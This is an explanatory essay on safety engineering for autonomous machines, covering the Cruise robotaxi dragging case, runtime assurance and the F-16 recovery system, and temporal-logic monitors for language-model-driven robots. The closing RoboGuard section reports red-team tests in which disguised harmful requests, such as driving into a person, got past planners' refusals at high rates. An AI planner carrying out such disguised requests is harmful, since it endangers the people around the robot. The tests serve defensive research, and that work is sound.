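The software never detected that the car was dragging someone. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, which made the left rear wheel turn differently from the other three. About 5.8 seconds after the collision, the accumulated difference put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, a category for technical faults, and this triggered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 3 seconds later.

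Cruise ranked these states from 1 to 5. A car in state 3 could still pull over, while a car in state 5 would stop quickly in its lane. A car in state 5 would therefore have stayed closer to the woman's original position than one in working order. It would have been safer for the robotaxi to stop at the first sign of resistance, whatever the cause, and stay there.

Cruise's report, written by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a meeting the next day at which a senior executive said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet. The car's programming would have let it search for a safe place for up to 100 feet or a full block. The wheel-sensor check may therefore have spared the woman considerably worse injuries, although nobody had designed it to detect a person.

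### How sure must a car be before it moves?

The comparison of harms for gates at the start also applies here, with the actions reversed. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as harmful as leaving the car in the lane with the risk that someone runs into it. The car should then stay put whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. Just after hitting something the size of a person, it would need very good evidence to get below that figure, far better than a side collision inferred from one visible leg.

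A designer might reply that cases like this are too rare to determine the default, and Cruise's managers took roughly this view on 3 October. When their engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, the managers decided that the data did not justify it, and one reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Three weeks later, after running simulations and reviewing past driving, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

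The risk is low for a single car, but the recall covered 950 driving systems. If each one drove 40,000 miles a year, the expected rate across the fleet would be between one such collision every two and a half years and nearly four a year. Cruise's cars had driven little more than 5 million miles in total when the first one happened, which fits the higher rate better, although a single event is weak evidence for any rate.

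The estimate also came from Cruise, which later admitted giving a false report about the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA was looking at more than this one crash. It had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

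Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permit. It then changed the collision software and said that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the same situation. The update fixes this combination of errors but doesn't settle what a car should do after the next collision that its sensors misread. The safer general rule is to stay put until somebody has checked.

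### Could somebody at a distance have stopped it?

The robotaxi had no driver, but it was monitored by Cruise's remote assistance team in Arizona, which received the first report of any accident. According to notes from the company's own interviews, one member saw the pedestrian hit the car and could "see and hear the bumps", while another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm either account, because one of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply.

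If the notes are right, the remote staff could watch the crash but could not prevent its worst part, the dragging. The car moved off 1.83 seconds after it hit the woman, so a person who needs 2 seconds to respond to an unexpected event would have been too late even if the pictures and the command had travelled instantly. A remote stop button might still have shortened the dragging, since the car took another 7 seconds to stop for good.

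A remote helper's options in such a case depend on whether the helper commands the car or only advises it. An adviser might suggest a route or answer a question about an obstacle, and the software then decides what to do. This protects passengers from a helper's mistakes and from a poor connection, but it also means that a helper who sees someone under the wheels can't be sure the car will stop. Direct control solves this problem, but any network delay then delays braking. At 18 mph, a car covers about 8 metres per second, so a quarter-second delay adds 2 metres of travel before the helper begins to react.

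Remote staff are therefore a poor fallback for emergency braking, but they could be a good one for deciding when a stopped car may move again. A car that has hit something could stay where it is until a person has looked through its cameras and released it. If this took two minutes, the car would usually just block a lane. Factory robots already need a separate start command after an emergency stop, whereas the Cruise car restarted itself almost as soon as it had stopped.

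This arrangement would require cameras that show the space under and beside the car, and a helper with enough time to check the images. Before its first meeting with Cruise, NHTSA asked whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. One wide-angle camera showed her legs, but a helper might well miss them on a screen with many images. If the images leave any doubt, the helper should keep the car still and send someone to the scene. The car may eventually have to be moved or lifted to free a trapped person, but rescuers beside it can judge that much better than a program or a remote helper.

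## Drones and fighter jets that hand control to a simpler safe controller

The Cruise robotaxi had a fallback manoeuvre, but nobody had shown that it was safe to perform with a person underneath the car. Runtime assurance is a way of designing control software so that engineers establish beforehand when the fallback is safe. A capable but unproven controller runs the machine. Engineers have proven a simpler backup controller safe from a known range of situations, and a monitor hands control to it before the machine leaves that range.

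*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists uses in cars, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms. The unproven controller can be a neural network or a human pilot.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow program they have proven correct and a fast one too complicated to prove. They can run the fast program, check that its list is in order, and use the slow program if the check fails or a timer runs out. They also have to prevent the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items, or it could return an ordered list of the wrong items. The final list is then always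 correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

Robot commands are harder to check because a program often cannot tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the machine stable after the command, and rejects the command if it might not. It accepts any other command, even one that sends a drone on a pointless detour.

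Sha's main example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

It might seem safer to have several teams each write a sophisticated controller and let the majority decide. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, goes through his argument against this. Sha assumed that a program becomes less reliable with complexity C and more reliable with development effort E. For a mission of fixed length, the chance of no failure is

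R = e^(−C/E).

With complexity C = 1 and development effort E = 10, a single program succeeds 90.5% of the time. If three teams split the same effort equally, each program succeeds only 74.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them succeeds 83.3% of the time, even if their faults are independent. If the effort is instead split equally between one program of full complexity and one a tenth as complex, they succeed 81.9% and 98.0% of the time. With a perfect check to hand control from the first to the second, a mission fails only when both programs do, about 0.4% of the time. That figure is too optimistic because no real check is perfect, but it shows why Sha wanted the second program to be simple rather than merely different.

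His group also built Telelab, a public demonstration in which people could upload their own software over the internet, even software with deliberate bugs, to balance a real upside-down pendulum. When the balancing got worse, Simplex took back control and kept the pendulum from falling. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, treated the design as a general technique for combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

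Sha named three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the designers planned for. The timing requirement later caused problems for drones.

### Three metres to stop

Suppose a drone is flying at a wall at 4 metres per second. It can brake at 4 metres per second squared, but 0.25 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The distance it needs is

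4 × 0.25 + 4² ÷ (2 × 4) = 1 + 2 = 3 metres.

If the monitor switches controllers only when the wall is 2 metres away, the drone travels another metre before it begins to brake and hits the wall at about 2.8 metres per second.

At 2 metres, though, the drone has not touched the wall, so it still satisfies a rule that only forbids touching it. Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of safe states, from which the machine can keep obeying the rules. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

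Even 3 metres is enough only if the unproven controller holds the drone's speed steady during the quarter-second delay. If it accelerates the drone towards the wall at 4 metres per second squared, the drone reaches 5 metres per second and needs 4.25 metres in total to stop. The designer has proven nothing about this controller, so the monitor has to allow for the worst command it could send. The monitor therefore intervenes earlier, but engineers can replace or retrain the controller without repeating the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on how the controller works.

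Engineers can calculate beforehand which states the monitor should treat as safe. This leaves little work for the robot's computer but becomes impractical for complicated machines. Alternatively, the robot can repeatedly simulate its own emergency manoeuvre and switch to the safe controller when the simulated manoeuvre is about to fail. This works better when the surroundings change, but small errors grow as the simulation runs further into the future.

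Instead of coming to a standstill, a drone with rotors can end the manoeuvre by hovering, an aeroplane by circling at a safe height, and a spacecraft by entering an orbit that keeps its distance from another spacecraft. These options partly solve the problem that a machine in the air cannot stay safe by doing nothing, but each uses fuel or battery charge.

Designers also have to decide when the monitor should hand control back. If it does so as soon as the drone is safe again, the unproven controller may fly straight back towards the wall, and control will switch back and forth. This can wear out motors and make the flight jerky. A latched design avoids the repeated switching by keeping the safe controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person giving approval.

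### 104 simulated hours with SOTER

In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built a programming language around this idea. An engineer names an unproven controller, a safe controller and a safety condition, and the software generates the monitor. They tried it on a drone patrolling a city with no wind, where all obstacles were fixed and known in advance.

The monitor runs at regular intervals of length Δ and follows two rules:

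- **Take over:** if the unproven controller is in charge and any possible commands could take the drone out of the safe region within 2Δ, switch to the safe controller.
- **Hand back:** if the safe controller is in charge and the drone has reached a smaller, "safer" region, return control to the unproven one.

The monitor looks two intervals ahead because it won't check again until one interval has passed, and the safe controller may then take up to another interval to start running. In the sample program, the interval Δ is 150 milliseconds, so the monitor looks 300 milliseconds ahead. With a longer interval, the switch would happen further from the obstacles, and the safe controller, which is slower, would fly more of the route.

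The same design protects the battery. The monitor calculates how much charge would remain if the drone used as much power as possible over the next two intervals, and triggers a landing if that might be too little to land from the greatest height the drone has reached. If a landing from that height takes 10% of the battery and two intervals at maximum power use another 2%, the drone starts to land when the charge falls below 12%. It returns to its mission only when the battery is more than 85% full. A third monitor covered the route planner, in which Desai and colleagues had planted bugs.

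On a short course, the unproven flight controller took 10 seconds on average but could collide with obstacles. The safe controller alone took 24 seconds. The combination took 14, a good result for the design because it kept most of the unproven controller's speed advantage.

Desai and colleagues' longer stress test went less well. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the drone covered about 1,505 kilometres and crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. The safe controllers took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, and the unproven controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time.

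In every crash, the monitor had switched to the safe controller, but the computer did not run it soon enough for the drone to recover. The mathematical proof assumes that each program runs on schedule, so the crashes don't contradict it. Desai and colleagues had used the timers of an ordinary operating system. They believed that a real-time operating system, which is designed to meet deadlines, would prevent such crashes, but left that for future work.

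The 34 crashes seem to be in addition to the 109 successful takeovers. If so, the safe controller took over too late in about a quarter of the emergencies. These totals come only from the simulator, although Desai and colleagues also flew real drones. They gave no crash count for the same flights without the monitors, so the test cannot show how many crashes the design prevented.

### Trimming the command

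Replacing the whole controller is drastic when a slightly lower speed would be enough. A safety filter changes the command instead. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that would keep the machine in the safe set, and passes safe commands on unchanged.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts only commands for which

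rate of change of h ≥ −k × h,

where k is a positive constant. This lets h fall quickly while it is large but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. For a drone flying straight at a wall, h can be the margin d, the distance left before the drone reaches the closest position the designer allows. The margin shrinks at the drone's speed v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ k × d.

With k = 1 per second and a margin of 2 metres, the highest speed allowed is 2 metres per second. The filter reduces a command of 4 metres per second to 2 and leaves a command of 1 unchanged. If the controller keeps commanding 4, the margin falls to 0.74 metres after one second and 0.10 metres after three, but in theory it never reaches zero.

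The constant k has to match how hard the drone can brake. A drone that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at k times its current speed. With k = 1 per second, a drone flying at 4 metres per second starts to slow at a margin of 4 metres and must brake at 4 metres per second squared, the most this drone can manage. With k = 2 per second, it could keep its full speed until the margin was 2 metres, but would then need to brake at 8 metres per second squared, twice its maximum.

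The simple rule also assumes that the drone's speed follows the command at once. If the commands set acceleration instead, h has to include speed. One possibility for a drone approaching a wall is

h = 2 × a × d − v²,

where a is the strongest braking available. This is positive only if the drone can stop with some margin to spare. At 4 metres per second and a margin of 2 metres, h is exactly zero for this drone, so any delay at all would take it past the limit.

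Filters give smoother motion than switches but need more computation. They also leave navigation to the original controller. If a drone's planner keeps commanding it to fly through a wall, the drone will creep towards the wall indefinitely, because the filter makes the command safe but doesn't find a way round.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real machine behaves too differently from the model. Suppose a damaged rotor limits the drone's braking to 3 metres per second squared. The drone then needs about 3.7 metres to stop, so if the monitor still switches 3 metres from the wall, the drone will hit it at 2 metres per second.

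Sensor errors have similar effects. If the distance sensor reads half a metre too far, the filter with k = 1 still allows a speed of half a metre per second when the true margin is zero. The usual remedy is to subtract the worst-case error, here half a metre, from every reading. But each such allowance shrinks the safe set, and in a narrow corridor nothing may be left of it. The filter would then keep the drone out of a corridor that a skilled pilot could fly through easily.

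An obstacle that the sensors miss is a worse problem than measurement error, because no error allowance covers it. SOTER's proof assumes that the drone's estimated state is accurate within known bounds, and its drone already had a map of every building. Given the Cruise car's false report of a side collision, even a proven controller could have chosen the same wrong manoeuvre. Runtime assurance protects well against bad commands, but much less well when the controller and the monitor both receive the same wrong information.

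### The F-16 that recovers from a dive

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter jet passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in under ten seconds. A warning voice called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the student's instructor radioed three times from another aircraft, but the student was unconscious and could not respond.

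The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) above the ground. The Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier.

Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the unproven controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and compares it with stored terrain data plus a safety buffer. If the two meet, it starts the recovery, then ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. This reverses the roles in the Uber test car, where a person was supposed to correct the machine.

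Preventing collisions came last in the designers' order of priorities:

| Priority | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | No recovery during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or if a system that Auto GCAS relies on has failed |
| 2 | Do not interfere | No recovery during landing; the pilot can turn the system off |
| 3 | Prevent collisions | Roll level and pull up when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain |

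Avoiding a collision does not come first in the order because a wrong recovery can itself destroy the aircraft. If the navigation system gave the wrong direction for up, Auto GCAS might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does nothing if it detects such a failure, even with terrain ahead. As in a rule cascade, the order determines which requirement takes priority when two conflict, and the default is to let the pilot fly.

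The second priority also serves safety indirectly. In a psychological study during the system's development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. They could then lose its protection on every later flight, just as factory workers lose the protection of safeguards they bypass.

The designers needed to know how late a recovery could safely start. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety and the timing. From the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS would count as free of nuisance if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would still just clear the ground. The student's aircraft was falling fast enough to lose more than 400 metres in that time. An alert pilot would already have pulled up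 by then, so a recovery should surprise only a pilot who isn't alert.

Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, start one by hand or switch the system off. For low flying, they can also choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection. An unconscious pilot needs the system most and cannot interrupt a recovery, so the override doesn't weaken protection in that case. The override is riskier when the pilot is awake but disoriented, because a pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft is climbing may fight a recovery that would save them.

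Hobbs and colleagues, whose lead author works for the US Air Force, describe the Arizona rescue in detail and refer to a reliability of 98% for Auto GCAS, which they say increased test pilots' trust. The rescue is convincing because the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was seconds from the ground, but it is only one success. To judge how well Auto GCAS performs in service, one would also have to count the crashes it failed to prevent and the recoveries it started needlessly. Its design also means that it does not recover a jet that is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, whose supporting systems have failed, or whose pilot has switched it off.

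The F-16 also has an advantage that few robots share. It uses a single recovery manoeuvre, similar to what pilots already learn, and the ground it has to avoid is fixed and mapped. A robot working among people has to avoid them as they move, and backing away from one person may take it towards another.

### Learned guardrails in 2026

Because safe sets are hard to calculate for complicated robots, some researchers train a neural network to estimate the danger. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis (Chen and Nan, 2026), uses such a network to combine a filter and a switch. Just before the robot executes an action, the network estimates the risk of collision. The guardrail leaves the action alone if the risk is low, makes a small correction if it is moderate, and hands control to a separate recovery controller if it is high. The controller that performs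 the task stays unchanged.

In 100 runs of a task where a robot arm had to reach past an obstacle, the guardrail reduced the share of runs with a collision from 70% to zero, and the arm still completed every task. In a test of moving objects over a wall, the guardrail raised the number of collision-free runs from 9 to 130 out of 150. It helped less in maze navigation, where it reduced the share of runs with a collision from 59% to 29% in the medium maze and from 65% to 41% in the large one.

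These are large improvements, but Chen and Nan's recovery controller is a trained network, so the design lacks the proven component that Simplex relies on. A hundred runs without a collision are also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Such a guardrail is a sensible extra layer for a robot that already has a reliable way to stop, but using it alone mostly means trusting two networks instead of one.

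### RoboAssist and the stop that stays on

*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put three safety layers on a Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid. The robot fetched instruments and supplies for a surgeon in simulated operations with real equipment but no patient. To do this, it must come close to a person who is concentrating on something else.

| Layer | What sets it off | Response | When the robot may continue |
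|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | The robot nears a protected area around the surgeon | It slows down, and stops at the boundary | When it is outside the area |
| Handover | An AI model that interprets camera images detects a risky approach or movement | The robot breaks off the handover and moves away | When the model judges the situation safe again |
| Runtime supervisor | Abnormal force, excessive joint speed or persistent shaking | The robot ends the task and blocks further motion commands | When it receives an explicit recovery signal from outside |

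The walking layer multiplies the commanded speed by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the robot approaches the protected area. This resembles the barrier rule, but Jia and colleagues don't derive the factor from the robot's braking ability, so they have no proof that the robot will stop in time. The factor also slows the robot in every direction, whereas a barrier function would limit only movement towards the surgeon. If the surgeon steps towards the robot and the protected area moves with them, the robot therefore cannot walk back out.

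The handover layer is far too slow to prevent a sudden impact. It responded an average of 4.8 seconds after the hazard, while the supervisor's force sensing took 20 milliseconds. A hand moving at 250 millimetres per second, the speed limit for a factory robot in manual mode, would travel 1.2 metres in 4.8 seconds and 5 millimetres in 20 milliseconds. However, force sensing can respond only after the robot has touched something. Jia and colleagues note that the two times start from different events, so the comparison is approximate.

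They also tested hazards the cameras couldn't see. The robot responded protectively in 40% of trials without the supervisor and 100% with it. Each condition had only five trials, so the true rate with the supervisor could plausibly be anywhere above about 57%. The result still makes sense, because a camera-based check cannot respond to something outside its view.

The supervisor overrides both other layers, and its stop is latched. In words, the rule for each moment is

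stopped now = fault now OR (stopped a moment ago AND no recovery signal).

The robot stays stopped even if the fault clears immediately. This prevents accidents like the one in which the factory robot hit a worker as soon as he had cleaned its sensor. The formula also keeps the stop on if a recovery signal arrives while the fault is still present.

A stop that holds is less helpful if the robot has trapped someone's hand. The supervisor outranks the handover layer, so the robot would no longer move away by itself. If the trapped hand kept the force reading high, the recovery signal wouldn't release the robot either. The people in the room would need another way to free the hand, such as an arm they can push aside during the stop. Jia and colleagues don't describe one, and they don't specify who may send the recovery signal or what that person should check first.

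## Robots checked against rules written in temporal logic

The rule that keeps RoboAssist stopped refers to the previous moment, so a program cannot apply it using only a single snapshot of the robot. Many safety rules similarly depend on order or duration. A robot may be allowed to open one valve only after closing another, and a robot that enters a fire exit does little harm unless it stays there. Temporal logic is a mathematical language for such rules. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Roboticists now use it to write formal specifications, which are requirements precise enough for a program to check.

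### Three rules in words and symbols

The most common version, linear temporal logic (LTL), starts from statements that are either true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". It combines them with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define the main ones:

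- **G p:** p is true now and always will be.
- **F p:** p is true now or will be at some later step.
- **X p:** p is true at the next step.
- **p U q:** p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true at some point.

A weaker version of "until", written p W q, also holds if q never happens, as long as p stays true forever. Three rules for a household robot then look like this:

| Rule in words | Formula | When the robot breaks it |
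|---|---|---|
| Never drive onto the epoxy floor | G ¬epoxy | At the first step onto the floor |
| Don't pick up the book before turning on the coffee machine | ¬holding_book W machine_on | When it picks up the book too early |
| After putting the book on the shelf, go to the television at some point | G (book_on_shelf → F at_television) | Only if it finishes without going there |

Moving the negation in a formula can change what it requires. G ¬epoxy requires the robot to stay off the floor at all times, but ¬G epoxy only requires it to be off the floor at least once. Tumova and colleagues print the second version in their worked example and describe it as avoiding the floor. A robot's owner can hardly be expected to notice a mistake that specialists made in a tutorial.

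### From a formula to a state machine

A program can turn an LTL formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads the robot's actions one by one. The coffee-machine rule needs three states:

| Current state | Robot picks up the book | Robot turns on the machine | Robot does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Violated | Free | Waiting |
| Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

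Before each action, a runtime monitor looks up the state the action would lead to and blocks the action if that state is "violated". The monitor needs to store only the current state, not everything the robot has done.

To enforce several rules, the program joins them with "and" and builds one larger machine. Ten rules like this one, each either waiting or free, can give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but the larger machine reveals conflicts between rules. If another rule forbids the robot to go near the television, then putting the book on the shelf leads to a state from which no sequence of actions obeys every rule. The monitor can block the robot from shelving the book, whereas ten separate monitors would each have allowed it.

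The television rule is harder to enforce by itself, because the robot can always go to the television later. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI software agents, builds on the computer scientist Fred Schneider's result that a program that only watches a run can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step. A designer can give the television rule such a step by checking it when the robot declares the task finished, or by setting a deadline.

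Rules in signal temporal logic (STL) can include deadlines. The formula G (too_close → F[0, 0.5] stopped) requires the robot to stop within half a second whenever it is too close. STL also works with measured quantities, so it can be used to calculate a margin, which is how far the robot was from breaking a rule. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people and its successive distances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 metres, its margin is the smallest surplus, 0.1 metres. A negative margin means the robot broke the rule.

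Monitoring one run takes little computation compared with planning a route that obeys the formula or proving that a controller always will. Tumova and colleagues explain that for STL, the planning and proof problems are generally undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. LTL problems are generally decidable, but according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), they can still require a great deal of computation in the worst case.

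### Safe-ROS: one rule for a nuclear inspection robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used LTL to check the safety stop of a robot meant to inspect nuclear waste stores in the UK. The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled vehicle with a lidar. Its navigation software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework that passes messages between a robot's programs. The software uses probabilistic methods to estimate the robot's position and plan its route, and these sometimes bring the robot too close to an obstacle. A separate safety system detects this and stops the robot. The arrangement resembles Simplex, with standing still as the simple fallback.

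Benjumea and colleagues chose a single requirement from an earlier hazard analysis and followed it through every stage of development:

| Stage | The requirement at this stage |
|---|---|
| Original requirement | Keep a safe distance from obstacles |
| Specific rule | On detecting an obstacle within 5 centimetres, stop immediately |
| Structured English | Whenever "too close" is true, the agent shall eventually satisfy "stopped" |
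| Temporal logic | G (too_close → F stopped) |
| Property to prove | Whenever the agent believes "too close", it eventually believes "stopped" |
| Program | When "too close" appears, send a stop signal and record "stopped" |

The requirement becomes weaker at the program level, where "immediately" turns into "eventually" because the tool that checks the program can handle neither explicit times nor the "next" operator. At half a metre per second, the robot would cover 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, but a robot that hit the wall and stopped a minute later would still satisfy the formula. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a separate timing check as future work.

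The last two rows involve another change. The safety program is an agent written in Gwendolen, a language in which decisions follow from explicit "beliefs" and plans. Each belief is an entry in a list. The program's only plan sends the stop signal and then adds "stopped" to the list, so the entry records that the program has tried to stop the robot. It would appear even if the motors ignored the signal.

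### What the proofs cover

For the first proof, Benjumea and colleagues ran a model checker on this agent. A model checker works through every possible execution of a program, whereas testing can only sample them. The checker confirmed the property in the fifth row of the table.

The second proof concerns the gate, a small program that either forwards velocity commands from the navigation software or replaces them with zero. Benjumea and colleagues rewrote its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that the gate outputs only zero velocity after a stop request and forwards commands unchanged when there is no such request. The second property also matters, because a gate that interfered when nothing was wrong would produce false refusals.

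However, the proof applies to the Dafny model, while the robot runs a Python version of the gate. The two may differ in how a stop ends. Benjumea and colleagues write that normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive, whereas the Dafny model stays stopped until a message cancels the request. The modeled gate also sends nothing when it receives a stop request. It waits for the next command and replaces it with zero. If the navigation software froze just after ordering the robot forward, whether the robot stopped would depend on what the wheels do when commands cease.

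Neither proof covers the step from the lidar to the belief "too close", which ordinary, unverified code handles by comparing the smallest lidar reading with 5 centimetres. A lidar measures from its own position, so somebody must also allow for the distance from the sensor to the robot's edge. Benjumea and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover perception errors, delayed messages or uncertainty in the motors. They also did not verify ROS's message system or the operating system.

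The safety system should ideally have its own computer and sensors, but in this prototype it shares them with the navigation software, so a dirty lidar could give both systems bad data. The two systems are written in different programming languages, which makes them less likely to contain the same bug.

In the tests, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. In a simulated waste store, it triggered the safety stop so often that Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the route planner to keep it away from unsafe areas. It still triggered the stop several times after that. In a laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. The researchers do not report how many trials they ran, and the result does not cover obstacles that the lidar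 missed.

They concede that a hardware cut-off could do the same job as their program. They chose the simple stop to demonstrate the method and hope to extend the method to behaviour that a switch cannot provide, such as leading the robot back to a door. That would also address their concern that a robot that stops beside a hazard isn't necessarily safe. But proving that the robot gets back to the door would require many more assumptions about the floor, the map and the wheels than proving that a program sends a stop signal.

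### A safety chip for household rules

A household robot directed by a language model needs many more rules, and its owner would probably prefer to state them in English. One option is to include them in the instructions to the model and hope that it obeys. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, took the rules out of the model's hands. Their "chip" is software that works in four steps:

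1. A person states each rule in English, and a language model translates it into LTL using a fixed vocabulary of objects and actions.
2. An expert checks the formulas.
3. The program combines them into one automaton, which examines each action that the planner proposes.
4. If the automaton rejects an action, a language model explains which rule the action would break, and the planner tries again.

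Yang and colleagues used the last step's language model only to explain the verdict. They did not trust it to decide whether an action breaks a rule, because such models can be unreliable classifiers.

In one test, the robot had to deliver a book to a shelf under ten rules, including the coffee-machine and television rules above. The chip blocked the robot from picking up the book until it had turned on the coffee machine. After the robot shelved the book, the chip blocked it from finishing until it had done several other errands. Some rules that are easy to say were awkward to formalise. For example, "You can visit the hallway at most three times" became a formula of several lines, with one "until" nested inside another.

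Yang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 planner 20 tasks in simulated homes, with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered objects. A run counted as safe if it broke no rule, and as successful if it completed the task.

| Method | Room rules: safe | Room rules: successful | Object rules: safe | Object rules: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
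| Planner without the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the planner's instructions | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| The same, reworded by experts | 54% | 100% | 62% | 96% |
| Safety chip, formulas unchecked | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

A correct monitor could hardly have scored below 100% in this test, because the formulas that the chip enforced also determined whether a run was safe, and the simulator supplied the true position and state of every object. The other rows are more informative. Clearer English barely improved the planner's compliance with the rules, so ambiguity was not the main problem. Mistranslated rules made some runs unsafe and blocked others from succeeding, so the chip depends heavily on the expert in step two.

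Yang and colleagues raised the maximum to ten rules in tests on a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot. The planner that had the rules in its instructions followed all of them in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules, but in none with more than five. The chip scored 100% throughout. The tests covered only two tasks and assumed correct translations and no mechanical failures. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and current models may well follow ten written rules better. There would still be a case for a separate check, since even a much better planner isn't guaranteed to follow every rule.

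### RoboGuard: formulas for the scene at hand

Someone still has to state every rule for the chip beforehand. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system designed to start from general rules instead. The main experiments used three: respect people's privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.

RoboGuard gives these rules to a language model together with a list of the robot's possible actions and its current map, which records places, objects and the connections between them. The model writes formulas for that scene. If the map shows a person at the place "ground_21", the harm rule produces

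G ¬goto(ground_21),

which forbids the robot to drive there. The privacy rule similarly forbids it to inspect the person. When the map changes, the model writes new formulas, so "always" in practice means until the next update.

The model that writes the formulas receives only the rules, the actions and the map. The user's instruction goes to a separate planner. A user may be able to get the planner to produce a harmful plan with a clever story, but that story doesn't reach the model writing the formulas.

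The second stage compares the plan with the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues describe it as following the user's plan as far as safety allows, but their algorithm returns the plan only if all of it passes the automaton's check. If even one step fails, the algorithm discards the whole plan and returns the safety formula instead. A robot can satisfy a formula that contains only prohibitions by doing nothing, so the "repair" may amount to a refusal.

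Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. They add that safety then depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant. One of their own examples shows how they can differ. The model reasons that if the robot enters a doorway, it "must leave immediately", and writes

G (goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)).

As in Safe-ROS, the formula replaces "immediately" with "eventually". Also, goto(doorway_1) stands for driving to the doorway, not for being there. A plan to drive to the doorway and then answer a question therefore appears to satisfy the formula, although the robot is still blocking the door. The designers' instructions to the model recommend this pattern, so even a better model might have made the same mistake.

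### How well RoboGuard worked

In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues tested 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. They tried each request in three kinds of surroundings, both in plain words and disguised to get past the planner's own refusals.

| Type of request | Harmful plans that got through without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 1.3% | 0.2% |
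| Standard disguise | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Disguise tailored to the planner by software | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Disguise tailored with full knowledge of RoboGuard's formulas and map | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The planner refused nearly all harmful requests that were worded plainly, so RoboGuard helped most when someone was deliberately trying to deceive the planner. The remaining failures came from formulas that the model omitted or wrote badly. In some scenes, for instance, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In a test in the office building, harmful plans got through 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it wrote the formulas directly.

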